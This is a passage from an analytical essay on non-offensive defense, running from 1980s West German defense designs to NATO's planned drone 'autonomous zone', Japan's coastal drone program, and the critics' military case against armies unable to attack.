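A barrier with only short-range weapons avoids this problem, but if the sensors fail or the attacker finds a way through, there are no tanks behind it to close the gap. The design is also expensive, and Conetta and Knight count Hannig's plan and Afheldt's first plan among those that rely most heavily on advanced weapons working as promised.

### Leaving out a part

Erwin Müller, another West German researcher, suggested leaving an army mostly as it was and removing something it would need for an invasion. An armored offensive in Europe needs bridging equipment, because a retreating defender blows up the bridges. It also needs mobile anti-tank weapons and air defenses that can travel with the columns. An army missing any one of these can't get far, however many tanks it has.

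At home the army would meet an invasion much as before, since most of the country's bridges would be standing at the start and fixed missiles could protect it from aircraft. Møller and his colleagues describe this as an approach rather than a full design, because it doesn't specify where to put the troops or how they should fight.

Leaving out equipment that an invasion would need is probably the cheapest of the proposals and the easiest to reverse, since a state with trained tank crews needs only to buy the missing equipment or borrow it from an ally. A lack of bridging equipment can also hurt the defender, whose counterattack inside Germany might have to cross the Weser after the invader had destroyed the bridges. Mobile air defense looks like a better thing to give up, particularly if the state also has a web of infantry. Each SAS infantry battalion would have its own air defense platoon,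 so tanks fighting at home would get some of their protection from troops who were already there. But the SAS also gave its mobile divisions their own air defenses, which suggests that it did not think the fixed ones were enough.

### Moving tanks back from the border

Several designs kept the tanks but stationed them away from the frontier. Infantry with anti-tank weapons would defend the border zone, and the tanks would come forward to deal with any invaders who got through. If both sides accepted such a zone, neither could launch an armored attack without first driving its tanks into the zone, and the other side would see them coming.

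Albrecht von Müller's plan had three belts. The first, covered by sensors and fire, would begin 5 kilometers inside West Germany and reach up to 50 kilometers into East Germany, with drones and mines that could detect their targets. Behind it, 40,000 active troops and 80,000 reservists would hold a 25-kilometer belt with guided weapons and obstacles. The third belt would contain NATO's tanks, almost as many as before but more spread out. Andreas von Bülow, a Social Democratic politician, wanted a belt of mostly static infantry 40 to 60 kilometers deep. The retired general Jochen Löser would have given the same job to light infantry that could move quickly between minefields and other prepared obstacles.

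In all three plans, the infantry would slow the invader and thin out its columns, and the tanks would finish the fight. The plans remove the chance of a surprise attack but do much less about a planned one. Conetta and Knight point out that a tank army 25 kilometers from the border would not reassure anyone worried that it might cross. Another problem with von Müller's plan is that its fire zone lies mostly in the other country.

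Von Müller also considered letting the defender invade the attacker in return, an idea called "conditional offensive superiority". Møller and his colleagues reject this because a rival could see the tanks but could not tell that they would be used only after an attack. They would allow at most a brief pursuit across the border. Withdrawing the tanks from the border creates a different danger, because moving them forward to defend the country in a crisis can look like preparation for an attack.

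### Lowering readiness

A state can get a similar effect by making its army slower to mobilize, without moving its units. It can keep some units as cadres, with a core of officers and specialists whom reservists join only in an emergency, or it can store ammunition far from the guns. Either step removes the army's ability to attack without preparation and gives observers a chance to notice the preparations.

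Lowered readiness would also slow a state's response to an invasion. The state would have to recognize the warning, recall the reservists and bring the ammunition to the guns while the troops still on duty held the border. If its rival had kept a large ready army, the state might lose the war before the reservists arrived. Lowered readiness is therefore hard to recommend to a state acting alone, and it does not change what the army can do once it has mobilized.

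Møller and his colleagues recommend almost the reverse for the most dangerous units. They suggest that tanks may have to stay ready and close to where they would fight, so that a government never has to rush them forward, and that plainly defensive troops can safely stand down. The SAS put its tanks inside the web for much the same reason. Mobilizing the web's infantry would hardly alarm a neighbor, because those soldiers have no means of travel.

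### Large states and small neighbors

Most of these designs were drawn up for West Germany, and they suited it. In other countries, the distances can make them unworkable. Møller and his colleagues put the distance from the border to the capital or main cities at less than 50 kilometers in Israel and about 1,000 in Russia. The full SAS belt, 86 kilometers deep, would not fit into Israel. Russia has room for one, but the mobility its forces need at home also threatens its small neighbors.

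Møller thought the spider and web could reduce this threat by making a force's mobility depend on whether it was inside its own borders rather than on how far it had to travel. A Russian tank unit could cross Russia by drawing supplies from one depot after another, but it would run short soon after it entered Estonia, where it had no depots.

This works best when the target is far from the border. An invader needs to carry less to attack a smaller neighbor, and a unit that left the last Russian depot with full fuel tanks might reach an important Estonian town before it had to refuel. Møller accepted that the web would not completely solve the problem.

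### Allies that have to travel

Small states would therefore still need allies, but a government that strictly adopted non-offensive defense couldn't keep a promise to help them, because its troops would depend on depots at home.

Møller's answer was to divide the means of attack among several countries, and it could draw on the SAS design. A country with a spider-and-web defense could contribute some of its mobile battalions to a multinational force, while another supplied aircraft carriers and a third supplied fighter-bombers. Each member would keep a defensive army for use at home. Møller hoped that the United Nations might eventually command the multinational force through the Military Staff Committee, which the UN Charter had created for such purposes.

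NATO's national corps stood side by side along the front in West Germany. Møller and his colleagues think this mixture unintentionally made the alliance less able to attack, since an offensive would have needed several governments to agree. The SAS plan kept the mixture, with West Germany providing all of the web but fewer than half of the mobile battalions.

The Warsaw Pact also mixed its national forces, but this made the alliance better suited to attack, because the Soviet Union had tied the East European armies closely to its own and controlled them. Dividing the capabilities needed for an attack among several countries restrains them only if each can refuse to take part. Those countries could then also refuse to help an ally under attack, and a small state that had given up its own means of counterattack would have to accept that risk. The arrangement also assumes that no member already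 has all of these capabilities, but the United States did.

### Who took up the ideas

Opposition parties supported the designs more than defense ministries did. West Germany's Social Democrats, who had lost power in 1982, made "structural inability to attack" a party goal in 1986. Von Bülow prepared a paper on the party's views for a defense institute in Washington the next year, and in 1988 he proposed a version of the spider and web for both alliances. Britain's Labour Party had adopted a related policy, called "defensive deterrence", in 1984. Researchers and politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands were also interested.

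NATO did not rebuild its forces along these lines. According to *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026), the American political scientist Barry Posen agreed with Unterseher at a workshop in Washington in January 1989 that cutting forces without restructuring them could leave both sides more exposed to surprise attack. But he thought a large shift toward the SAS design was not yet feasible and that the two alliances might do better to cut and restructure step by step.

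Neutral countries came closer to non-offensive defense in practice, though mostly for their own reasons. Møller and his colleagues suggest that the Nordic countries' policies fit the idea fairly well. They also note that Switzerland had the most tank-heavy army in Europe, though few people would call the country aggressive. Swiss planners had looked at non-offensive defense in the 1980s, and the Swiss strategist Gustav Däniker, who contributed to the same volume, uses that experience to argue that such a defense would not work militarily.

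The most important government to endorse the idea was the Soviet Union, which the designs had been meant to stop. It adopted the idea under Gorbachev in 1986 and 1987, before any major NATO government had done so.

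## The case that drones and AI make defense without invasion forces workable

The West German designs were hard to carry out with the technology of their day. Hannig's fire barrier needed sensors and missiles that worked at once, and the SAS web needed about 300,000 soldiers. Armies can now buy small guided weapons in bulk, watch a front almost continuously, and use machines in place of many of those soldiers. If these tools work well enough, a country could stop an armored invasion without keeping an armored force of its own.

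### What the designers of the 1980s lacked

An invader can no longer count on surprise. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, the American planner who led the design of NATO's new defense project in eastern Europe, says in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026) that drones and sensors now make it very difficult to gather troops and move them. This hurts an invader more than a defender, because the invader has to drive columns of vehicles over open ground and bring fuel up behind them, while the defender can wait under cover.

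Defenders still have to spread out. *Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*, an account of the NATO project by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, says that on the eastern border a strike can follow detection in as little as three to five minutes, and that formations that stay in one place are quickly destroyed. Afheldt's scattered teams would suit these conditions if they could all fire on an attacker together. Cheap drones now give small teams the range to do this, and a shared data network can send every team the target's position within seconds.

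The weapons are also far cheaper than what they destroy. The Alliance describes systems costing a few hundred dollars that destroy equipment worth millions. If only one in fifty $500 drones destroyed a tank, the defender would spend $25,000 on drones for each tank destroyed, while a modern tank costs several million dollars. Operators, sensors and communications add to the defender's costs, but they would have to raise them a hundredfold to erase the advantage.

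AI matters here mostly because it reduces the number of people needed to operate drones. The SAS had planned for combat drones too, but an operator had to steer each one through a fiber-optic cable. In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data network for the NATO project, says that people decide what a drone does but need not fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots". Small states on a long border gain the most because they have few soldiers to spare.

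For non-offensive defense, the most useful feature of uncrewed ground systems may be that they are bad at taking ground. Rosenberg says they cannot yet maneuver and take ground particularly well, which is why he wants to save human soldiers for those tasks. A force made up mainly of such machines could therefore wreck an invading army but would struggle to occupy the country it came from. Afheldt had wanted the same from his light infantry. But engineers are working to remove this limit, and Ukraine reportedly captured a Russian position in April 2026 using only unmanned systems.

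### Why defending might cost less, and where the argument fails

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that defensive autonomous weapons are likely to be cheaper than offensive ones because they do not need to move and their designers can know in advance where they will fight.

A weapon that stays put needs no engine or navigation. It can draw power from a cable and report over a buried line that an enemy cannot jam by radio. Its makers can train its recognition software on the road it will watch, in fog and under snow, while an attacker's machines have to cope with places their makers may never have seen. Kallenborn's example is the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that Russia tried out in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometers away, and its remote control had a shorter range than expected. Its sensors and weapons were also useless while it was moving, a problem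 a fixed gun would have avoided.

Machines such as drones also cost less than soldiers to keep idle, because soldiers must be paid even when they aren't fighting. This matters for a defense spread across a whole country.

Even so, a fixed weapon can easily be in the wrong place. Suppose a country spreads its weapons evenly along a border of length L. Each has a range r, and the enemy attacks on a front of width w. Only the weapons close enough to reach that front can fire, and their share of the total is:

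(w + 2r) / L

NATO's project covers about 3,500 kilometers. If the attack comes on a front of 30 kilometers and fixed weapons with a range of 10 kilometers are spread evenly along the line, only those in a 50-kilometer stretch can reach the fighting, or one in 70. The attacker can bring most of its mobile weapons to the same spot. To buy the same firepower at the point of attack for the same money, fixed weapons would have to cost about one-seventieth as much as equally effective mobile ones, and leaving out an engine will not save that much.

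A range of 100 kilometers improves the share to about one in 15, but weapons with that range fail Galtung's test. A defender that keeps its ranges short is helped by lakes, marshes and forests, which leave an armored force fewer places to attack. Sensors that spot troops gathering may also give the defender time to truck its weapons to the threatened sector. Trucking them brings back some mobility, but only as much as the SAS allowed its tanks.

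The price advantage also depends on what the enemy sends. If an attacker launches cheap drones instead of tanks, the advantage shifts to the attacker, because the defender then fires costly missiles at cheap targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance concedes that interceptors now cost more than the threats they defeat. The American response is to intercept drones with other drones. In 2025 US soldiers were training Polish and Romanian troops on one such system, Merops, according to Army Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new Eastern Flank Deterrence* (2025). Brigadier General Curtis King, who commanded the Army's air defenses in Europe, said the interceptors cost less than traditional missiles and that factories can build them much faster. Drones that get through can damage a country but not occupy it, so the case for cheap autonomous weapons is much stronger against invasion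 than against bombardment.

Planners at the US Army's V Corps hope to force an invader to choose between spending expensive munitions on cheap unmanned systems and letting those systems wear down its troops (Blanco 2026, *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*).

Both ideas assume that the defender can build enough machines and keep them up to date. Rosenberg considers industry the main obstacle because Western factories cannot yet produce enough of these weapons at an affordable price or replace them quickly enough. He also wants software and hardware updates to reach units within weeks, since equipment bought through the usual procedures may be outdated when it arrives. The need for frequent updates weakens the case for idle machines. A country that fills its depots with drones in 2027 may find in 2030 that an enemy has learned to jam most of them. It would do better to keep a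 modest stock and factories that can expand production quickly, but then it has less to fire on the first day of a surprise attack.

### NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative

The closest thing to a modern fire barrier is the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, which the US Army in Europe and NATO's Allied Land Command are developing together. General Christopher Donahue, who led both commands, announced it in July 2025 under the name Eastern Flank Deterrence Line. The network is meant to run from Finland to Romania (Stanciuc 2026, *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank*).

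Planners designed it to counter a quick land grab. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia gathered between 150,000 and 190,000 troops under the guise of exercises. Rosenberg expects Russia to be able to pose a similar threat to NATO within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending. He fears Russia would seize a piece of allied territory before the alliance could agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep it. NATO used to rely heavily on the threat of severe punishment after an attack, but it now aims to stop the troops from taking any ground at all. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and advocates of non-offensive defense would recognize the approach.

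#### The autonomous zone

Along the border, NATO wants a belt in which machines do nearly all of the early fighting. Brigadier General Chris Gent of Allied Land Command calls it an "autonomous zone" in Ruitenberg (2026), *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*. Only unmanned systems would operate there, so machines would absorb the first losses. Rosenberg divides the zone into three layers:

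| Layer | Purpose | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Find and track Russian forces | Sensors, aerial drones and ground vehicles |
| **Disruption** | Break up and weaken the attack | One-way attack drones, bomber drones and other small munitions |
| **Destruction** | Destroy the forces that remain | Long-range precision missiles, longer-range drones and weapons in shipping containers |

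Obstacles would reinforce the machines. Poland is already building bunkers under its East Shield program, and the Baltic states are installing fortifications and sensors. The planners hope that Russian troops would lose enough of their numerical advantage while crossing the zone for NATO's soldiers to maneuver against them. The units running the zone would come mostly from Finland, Poland, the three Baltic states, Germany and the Netherlands, and Rosenberg says the United States would not play the main role. Each member decides what it will contribute, according to Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, another NATO officer, in UNN's *Deterring Russia*.

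#### The data network and the rules for firing

A "data backbone" would connect thousands of sensors and weapons belonging to different governments. Each country would store its data in its own cloud and share what the others need to see. Gent describes the goal as letting sensors trigger weapons across borders, so a launcher in one country could engage an incoming threat detected in another.

He also identifies the main legal obstacle, which is that NATO members differ on how far they will let an autonomous sensor set off a weapon. Peacetime drone incursions have already forced some governments to face a similar problem, because a drone they shoot down could cause damage where it lands.

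Officials say that people will stay in charge. Lowin said in January 2026 that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", the news site SpaceWar reported. That could mean either that an officer approves every target, or that an officer switches on an automatic system and answers for what it does. Schiff's version is stricter, because a person makes the final decision on each strike. Applying that rule takes time, which matters if a target can be found and hit within five minutes. If two countries linked their systems, the slower set of rules would presumably apply to the link.

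#### What exists and what is planned

NATO has mostly run trials so far. German forces used unmanned ground vehicles and counter-drone equipment in Lithuania in September 2025. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Forging Strength through Unity* (2025) describes a demonstration in Finland that December, which focused on keeping machines and data links working under difficult conditions. Latvian troops tested ground robots in May 2026, and Latvia hosted another trial in October to see whether equipment from different suppliers could work together to detect and respond to drones.

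Counter-drone defense comes first. Allied Land Command aims for an initial capability in 2027, and Latvia is one of eight countries in the first group, according to *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026). The command has finished one development stage of the common platform but has given no dates for individual Latvian sites. *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026) reports that Lowin's goal for the whole concept was the end of 2027 "if possible". That looks optimistic for a zone thousands of kilometers long, since its first component is due to reach only an initial capability that year.

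The European Union has a parallel project, the Drone Wall, which is due to be partly operational in late 2026 and complete a year later. Vllasi and Scheidegger (2026), in *Unity or Fragmentation?*, trace it to Estonia and Latvia, where companies agreed to collaborate on counter-drone systems before the EU had a program to fund them. Both countries border Russia and could not wait for a common European plan. Their example supports the claim that small states can start building a defensive system by themselves, although detecting and shooting down drones is a much smaller job than stopping an army.

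#### A barrier with an offensive behind it

The autonomous zone resembles Hannig's barrier, but NATO's officers do not present the initiative as purely defensive. Gent says it includes "both offensive and defensive effectors" (effectors are weapons and other means of acting on a target). Rosenberg objects to calling it simply a defensive concept. He thinks its real deterrent value lies in the ability to maneuver and to threaten something Russia cares about.

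After a war game in April 2025, Rosenberg's team first worked out how to break through the dense air defenses and missile forces that Russia could use to keep NATO reinforcements away. Donahue asked for the uncrewed defense in depth about a month later. In his July speech, printed in the U.S. Army's *Transcript* (2025), he said that NATO could take down the defenses of Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, from the ground and faster than ever before. He also asked companies for a common launcher able to fire both offensive and defensive munitions, so an observer would learn little about the launchers' purpose by counting them.

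The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance goes further, describing a "dual function" for the project: to stop a Russian offensive and to teach allied forces how to advance through similar Russian defenses. It also says that NATO could extend the uncrewed zone eastward before a crisis, once governments changed the permissions. The extension could stay on allied soil, but the Alliance does not specify how far east it would go, which a Russian planner would want to know.

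Rosenberg calls the initiative a new version of AirLand Battle, the US Army's 1980s doctrine for striking Soviet forces far behind the front. Advocates of non-offensive defense had opposed such plans.

NATO could in principle build only the parts that fit non-offensive defense: obstacles, sensors, interceptor drones and short-range attack drones, run by national crews who have no means of advancing. The initiative shows that a large alliance considers such a barrier worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that a barrier would be enough, because the planners who know the project best insist on also keeping the ability to attack.

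### Japan's coastal drones and long-range missiles

Japan has followed an "exclusively defense-oriented" policy for decades. Under the government's definition, Japan uses force only after an attack, keeps that force to the minimum needed for self-defense, and limits the capabilities it owns to the same minimum. Japanese governments have long held that this rules out intercontinental missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers. Because the policy covers what Japan may own as well as how it may fight, it comes closer to non-offensive defense than a promise never to start a war would. But the government decides what the minimum is and can raise it as threats grow.

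Japan's new coastal program resembles what the 1980s advocates of non-offensive defense might have designed for an island. SHIELD, short for Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense, would use large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and under it to find and attack an approaching fleet. An invader has to come by sea, in expensive ships that offer little cover, and small drones cannot carry an army overseas to attack another country. The fiscal 2026 defense budget, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, set aside about 100 billion yen for the program. The system is due by March 2028.

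The same budget included about 970 billion yen for long-range missiles, nearly ten times as much. Japan is buying 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles with a range of about 1,600 kilometers. It has also extended the range of its own Type 12 anti-ship missile to about 1,000 kilometers and planned to station the first of these in Kumamoto, in the southwest, by March 2026. From there, they can reach the Chinese mainland.

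The government says that the missiles are consistent with its policy because it would use them only in response to an attack and never pre-emptively. A Tomahawk would still count as offensive under Galtung's test. Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 gives a military reason for buying the missiles. Neighboring countries have built so many missiles, and such advanced ones, that Japan doubts interceptors can stop them all, and it wants to be able to hit back to prevent further attacks. Coastal drones could sink a landing fleet, but they could not stop a launcher hundreds of kilometers inland from firing.

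## The military case against giving up the ability to attack

In the 1980s, critics of non-offensive defense argued that an army unable to cross the border leaves its enemy safe at home and free to choose when and where to attack. These critics included the American analysts Stephen Flanagan and Steven Canby and the British writers Charles Dick and David Gates. Gates asked in the title of one article whether the idea was "a strategic contradiction", and his book *Nonoffensive Defence* (Gates, 1991) examined it as an alternative strategy for NATO. The same objection applies to Japan's coastal drones, which cannot reach a missile launcher deep inside China.

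Senior officers had similar doubts. *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle 1989), a survey of military theory, quotes General Galvin telling a committee of Congress that to defend, "you have to have the same abilities that you do to attack". Galvin said he judged the Soviet army by its doctrine, its exercises and where it kept its supplies, rather than by its large number of tanks alone. Møller agreed about the tanks but concluded that a state could keep some of them and leave out the supplies.

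### A safe place to attack from

A state that does not fear invasion can withdraw its army across the border after a failed attack, replace its losses and choose when to attack again. It also needs few troops to guard its own territory, so it can use more of them to attack.

Unterseher counts China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 as a success for the defense. China sent 80,000 soldiers, 1,000 tanks and 1,500 guns into the north of the country. Vietnam had almost no combat troops there, but it had up to 200,000 construction troops, mostly raw conscripts with light weapons and explosives for building roads. Led by officers who had fought the Americans, they used the mountains to block the Chinese columns and sent small squads to attack the columns' flanks. China wanted to humiliate Vietnam with a quick victory. Instead, its army took weeks to capture the border city of Lang Son, suffered 20,000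 to 25,000 casualties and withdrew.

Vietnam's defense had saved Hanoi, but Vietnam could not follow the withdrawing Chinese troops, so China had no strong reason to stop attacking. China shelled the border region for much of the next decade, and its troops attacked again in 1984.

Missile launchers can attack from the safety of their own country's territory, whereas an invading army has to leave it to take land. An article in the American defense journal War on the Rocks calls Europe's emphasis on missile defense a losing strategy because interceptor production is not keeping up with Russia's missiles. Unterseher's own plan for Ukraine, which relies on artillery, air defense and light mobile troops, leaves the protection of cities against ballistic missiles to a future European system.

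He answers the sanctuary argument by saying that strikes far behind the front seldom achieve what their planners promise. German air raids on England in the First World War stiffened British resistance. German arms production peaked in 1944, while the Allies were bombing Germany. In 1999 NATO expected Yugoslavia to give in within three days, but Yugoslavia held out for eleven weeks, and the loss of Russian support may have mattered as much as the bombs. In 2006 Israel bombed southern Lebanon for weeks with precision weapons, but Hezbollah could still fight its ground troops.

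These cases are good evidence against trying to bomb a country into surrender, but weaker evidence against striking the targets an attack depends on. The bombers that failed to break German morale also wrecked Germany's synthetic fuel plants in 1944, which left aircraft and tanks short of fuel. A defender that gives up such strikes can tolerate an enemy army being safe in its own territory if it can defeat each new invasion without unacceptable losses. But it has no comparable defense against missiles unless it can intercept most of them.

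### The attacker's choice of time and place

Antoine-Henri Jomini, a contemporary of Clausewitz, thought the attacker usually had the advantage in any single operation because it could bring most of its army against a fraction of the enemy's. Lanchester's square law, published by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester in 1916, quantifies this idea. Lanchester applied the law to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar, and Biddle repeats the calculation.

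Suppose 40 British ships meet 46 equally good enemy ships. If they fight one general battle, the larger fleet wins with √(46² − 40²), or about 23, ships left. Nelson instead cuts the enemy line into two halves of 23. He sends 32 ships against one half and leaves 8 to delay the other. The 32 win with about 22 ships left. The 8 lose, but they reduce their opponents to between 21 and 22. When the survivors meet, the British win with five ships left.

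An attacking army can choose where along a front to concentrate its forces. Suppose two armies of 40 divisions each face each other across ten sectors. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it puts four divisions in each sector. The attacker puts three opposite each of nine sectors and the remaining 13 at the tenth, where it outnumbers the defender 13 to four even though the armies are equal in size.

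A conventional defender would send reserves to the tenth sector and pull troops out of the quiet ones. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who wrote about the military balance in Europe, thought this race to reinforce was one of the main factors in whether an armored attack would break through. Fighting thins the defender's line, and if the attacker replaces its losses faster, the line eventually gives way. Infantry who fight only in their home districts cannot reinforce other sectors. Soviet planners also intended to send fast armored groups along widely separated routes to find gaps and keep NATO's reserves apart.

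Conetta and Knight reply that a web covering the whole country has no large gaps to find. Its teams would report the armored groups at once, and a breakthrough would do less damage because there would be no central headquarters or supply base to overrun. Barry Posen's point that an advancing column has to use more and more of its troops to guard its flanks also supports their argument. A corridor 12 kilometers wide and 36 kilometers deep has 72 kilometers of flank, and in the SAS design hostile infantry would already be in place along all of it.

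Covering a whole country still spreads a defender's weapons very thinly. Unterseher's plan for Ukraine uses 540 guns and rocket launchers to protect 500,000 square kilometers. They form 60 gun batteries, each covering about 5,000 square kilometers, and 30 rocket batteries, each covering about 15,000. If the batteries were evenly spaced, each point would be within range of one and a half of them on average, or nine weapons. Conetta and Knight cite an estimate that a Soviet breakthrough attack would have 80 to 100 guns for every kilometer of front.

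Unterseher would put more batteries along the likely invasion routes, and it takes far fewer guided shells than unguided ones to hit a vehicle. But even five times the average density would be only 45 weapons. His plan could probably stop a column on the move. Its success against an attacker that has had months to assemble its artillery would depend on early warning and on the defender's willingness to move its own guns toward the threatened sector in time.

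### Retaking lost land

An attacker may want only a strip of territory. It can seize the land in a few days, dig in and offer a ceasefire. The victim then has to attack to recover the land, while the invader has the advantages of home ground and prepared positions.

Clausewitz argued that a defender should strike back before the attacker can dig in. Biddle explains that Clausewitz saw defense as waiting followed by attack, and considered a wholly passive defense absurd. An advancing army weakens as it leaves garrisons behind and stretches its supply lines. Eventually it reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where it is too weak to go on but has not yet prepared to defend itself. A defender that cannot counterattack is unable to take advantage of this weakness.

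This is a strong argument against Afheldt's first design, which had no tanks, but a much weaker one for an invasion army. A defender keeps the advantages Clausewitz had in mind while it counterattacks within its own country, but loses most of them to the enemy once it crosses the border. Clausewitz did think a victorious defender could advance into enemy territory, but his reasons for calling defense stronger support a force like the SAS spider, which fights only at home.

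They also assume that a country has enough territory to retreat and wait. Clausewitz preferred to retreat into the interior and let the invader wear itself out. Russia had the space to do this in 1812, but West Germany was too small. A small country has to counterattack early, near the border, while the invader is still fairly strong.

Some advocates replied more radically that they expected weapons to become so accurate that any movement toward the enemy would cause unacceptable losses, for the counterattacker as well as the invader. If they were right, keeping tanks would not let the defender retake lost land. But this is a large concession, because it implies that the defender permanently loses whatever the invader takes in the first days.

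Unterseher himself accepts that Ukraine has to counterattack, because he doubts it can survive as a state without the occupied regions. He wants precise artillery to open the way for light troops, a combination he says has already worked in Ukraine. The 39 mobile battalions in his long-term plan would ride in ten-ton vehicles armed with light cannon, grenade launchers or anti-tank missiles. They could deal with a column that had slipped through the defenses, but would have great trouble breaking through a fortified line behind minefields.

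### Helping an ally

If every member of an alliance can fight only at home, the alliance is of little use to a member under attack. Møller's multinational force was one answer, but any country holding an essential part of the force could refuse to send that part.

A simpler answer is to distinguish reinforcing an ally from advancing into enemy territory. German troops can reach Lithuania by rail, road and ship through friendly countries, using civilian transport and Lithuanian depots. To advance from Lithuania into Belarus, they would need to carry their own fuel, bridge rivers under fire and bring their air defenses with them. An army can therefore be good at reinforcing allies even if it is bad at attacking. The SAS relied on this distinction when it assigned more than half of its mobile battalions in West Germany to the allies.

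Giltner (2025) makes a related proposal for today's NATO in *Their Own Two Feet*, a paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors a smaller US military role abroad. He argues that a European-led alliance with a defensive doctrine could deter Russia without American troops on the continent. A defensive doctrine is a looser commitment than a force that cannot invade, but his proposal shows that an alliance need not plan to win by advancing.

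But reinforcements have to arrive, and some of the Russian missiles and air defenses that could keep them away are in Kaliningrad. To disable those weapons, an alliance would have to strike Russian territory. It could avoid this by stationing the troops in advance, which would be expensive, and by giving the Baltic states enough weapons to hold out. This gives the critics a good case for some long-range weapons, but not for an army that could advance on Minsk.

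### Huntington's threat of retaliation

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed that NATO answer a Soviet invasion with an immediate conventional offensive into Eastern Europe. His idea attracted enough attention that Dunn (1984) devoted an edited volume to it, *Military Strategy In Transition Defense And Deterrence In The 1980s*.

An attacker facing a purely defensive force can lose only the troops it sends, so it can decide in advance how much to risk. A force that can retaliate also threatens what the attacker already has. For the Soviet Union, this was control of Eastern Europe, where many people would have welcomed NATO's troops. Soviet commanders would also have had to hold forces back to protect that control.

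In Fearon's terms, Huntington was trying to prevent war by raising its costs. But an army able to invade in retaliation can also invade first. In the stable case from Fearon's model, attacking first raised the probability of victory by 0.10, and the two sides' costs came to 0.30. Suppose both sides now build armies for retaliation, which raises the total cost of war to 0.50 but lets whoever attacks first win eight times in ten. Attacking first then raises the probability of victory by 0.60, so peace is less stable despite the higher costs. Building for retaliation helps only if it raises the costs of war by more than it raises the advantage of attacking first.

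Mearsheimer, who did not support non-offensive defense, wrote that "any military force that can effect a mobile defense surely has significant offensive capability".

Conetta and Knight also doubt that such an offensive would work. NATO had already moved partway toward Huntington's position, with plans for early counteroffensives and strikes on Soviet reinforcements. The two argue that by attacking early, NATO would give up much of the benefit of fighting from prepared ground and make the war's outcome depend on its first few moves. It would then need large reserves in case the attack failed, and it was already short of troops.

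The designs left some threat of retaliation in place. Most of them called for removing short-range nuclear weapons from West Germany, but the United States, Britain and France would have kept their long-range ones. A country such as Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, would lose much more by giving up the ability to retaliate with conventional weapons.

### What the combat simulations found

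Some of these disagreements were about how many vehicles a given force could destroy, which researchers can at least begin to estimate by simulation. Reiner Huber, Hans Hofmann and Karl Steiger, at the West German armed forces' university in Munich, used a computer model of fights between battalions and regiments to compare several "reactive" defenses with one another and with conventional mobile forces. Reactive units wait in or near prepared positions and respond mainly with fire. The scenario was the opening defense of Central Europe against the first wave of Warsaw Pact armies.

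At that level the reactive designs did well. According to Unterseher, the 1984 results showed that the SAS network, which packed its troops more densely than Afheldt's, wore down an advancing force significantly better. Unterseher helped design the SAS network, so he had an interest in the result.

However, success in a battalion's fight did not carry over to the whole theater. The fight begins with the defenders already in the attacker's path, but in a real war most static units would be somewhere else. A planner would need several static battalions to replace each mobile one, and the exchange rate was poor for most of the designs.

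In an invented example, an attack is equally likely to fall on any of ten sectors. A static battalion has a one-in-ten chance of being in the right place, while a mobile battalion that can reach half of the sectors in time has a one-in-two chance. If both fight equally well, one mobile battalion is worth five static ones. Even if prepared positions let a static battalion destroy twice as many vehicles, replacing one mobile battalion would still take two and a half static ones.

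The SAS design could reduce this disadvantage because reservists are cheap and some of the web's weapons could reach into neighboring sectors. It also kept a mobile force. The simulations are therefore the strongest evidence against designs with no mobile troops, and they offer little support for the critics' case for an army that can operate outside the country.

In 1976 the West German army's infantry school at Hammelburg simulated a large Soviet artillery bombardment. Infantry in ordinary trenches lost 30 percent of their strength, about the level at which a unit usually stops functioning, but squads with overhead cover lost only 10 percent. Armored units did no better, with mechanized infantry losing up to 40 percent of their vehicles and a quarter of the tanks left unable to move. Heavy shelling is therefore a poor reason to prefer armored troops to light troops in shelters.

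A 1985 Dutch defense ministry study, which Flanagan cited against non-offensive defense, found that infantry attacks with artillery support could severely weaken a defense built mainly to stop tanks. This is a serious problem for teams whose best weapon is an anti-tank missile. The SAS teams could at least call on mortars and artillery against that infantry, while Afheldt's teams had only rockets fired from the rear.

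### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. If this is right, a defensive force can seemingly be much smaller than the force it has to stop. Mearsheimer used the rule in the 1980s to argue that the Soviet Union could not win quickly in Central Europe. Joshua Epstein, an American defense analyst who built a rival model of combat, disputed the rule, and the two debated it in the journal *International Security* in 1989.

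Mearsheimer meant the rule to apply to a battle at one point on the front. In Epstein's model, no fixed ratio decides the result, because both sides make choices as they fight. The attacker chooses how hard to press, and pressing harder raises its losses. The defender can reduce its losses by giving ground. How fast the front moves depends on how these choices interact. This matters for non-offensive defense because teams tied to their own districts are less free to withdraw than a mobile army.

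Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is each soldier's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. The rule that three attackers only just balance one defender therefore requires the defender to be nine times as effective. Biddle works out a more modest case where each defender is three times as effective as each attacker. The attacker then needs a local advantage of only about 1.7 to one. With 200 soldiers against 100, it wipes out the defenders and loses about 100 of its own.

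Another of Lanchester's laws covers fights in which soldiers cannot concentrate their fire so well. In these fights, strength rises in proportion to numbers, and a threefold advantage in effectiveness is enough to justify the rule. Biddle reports that researchers had repeatedly tried to match Lanchester's laws to real battles, without a conclusive result.

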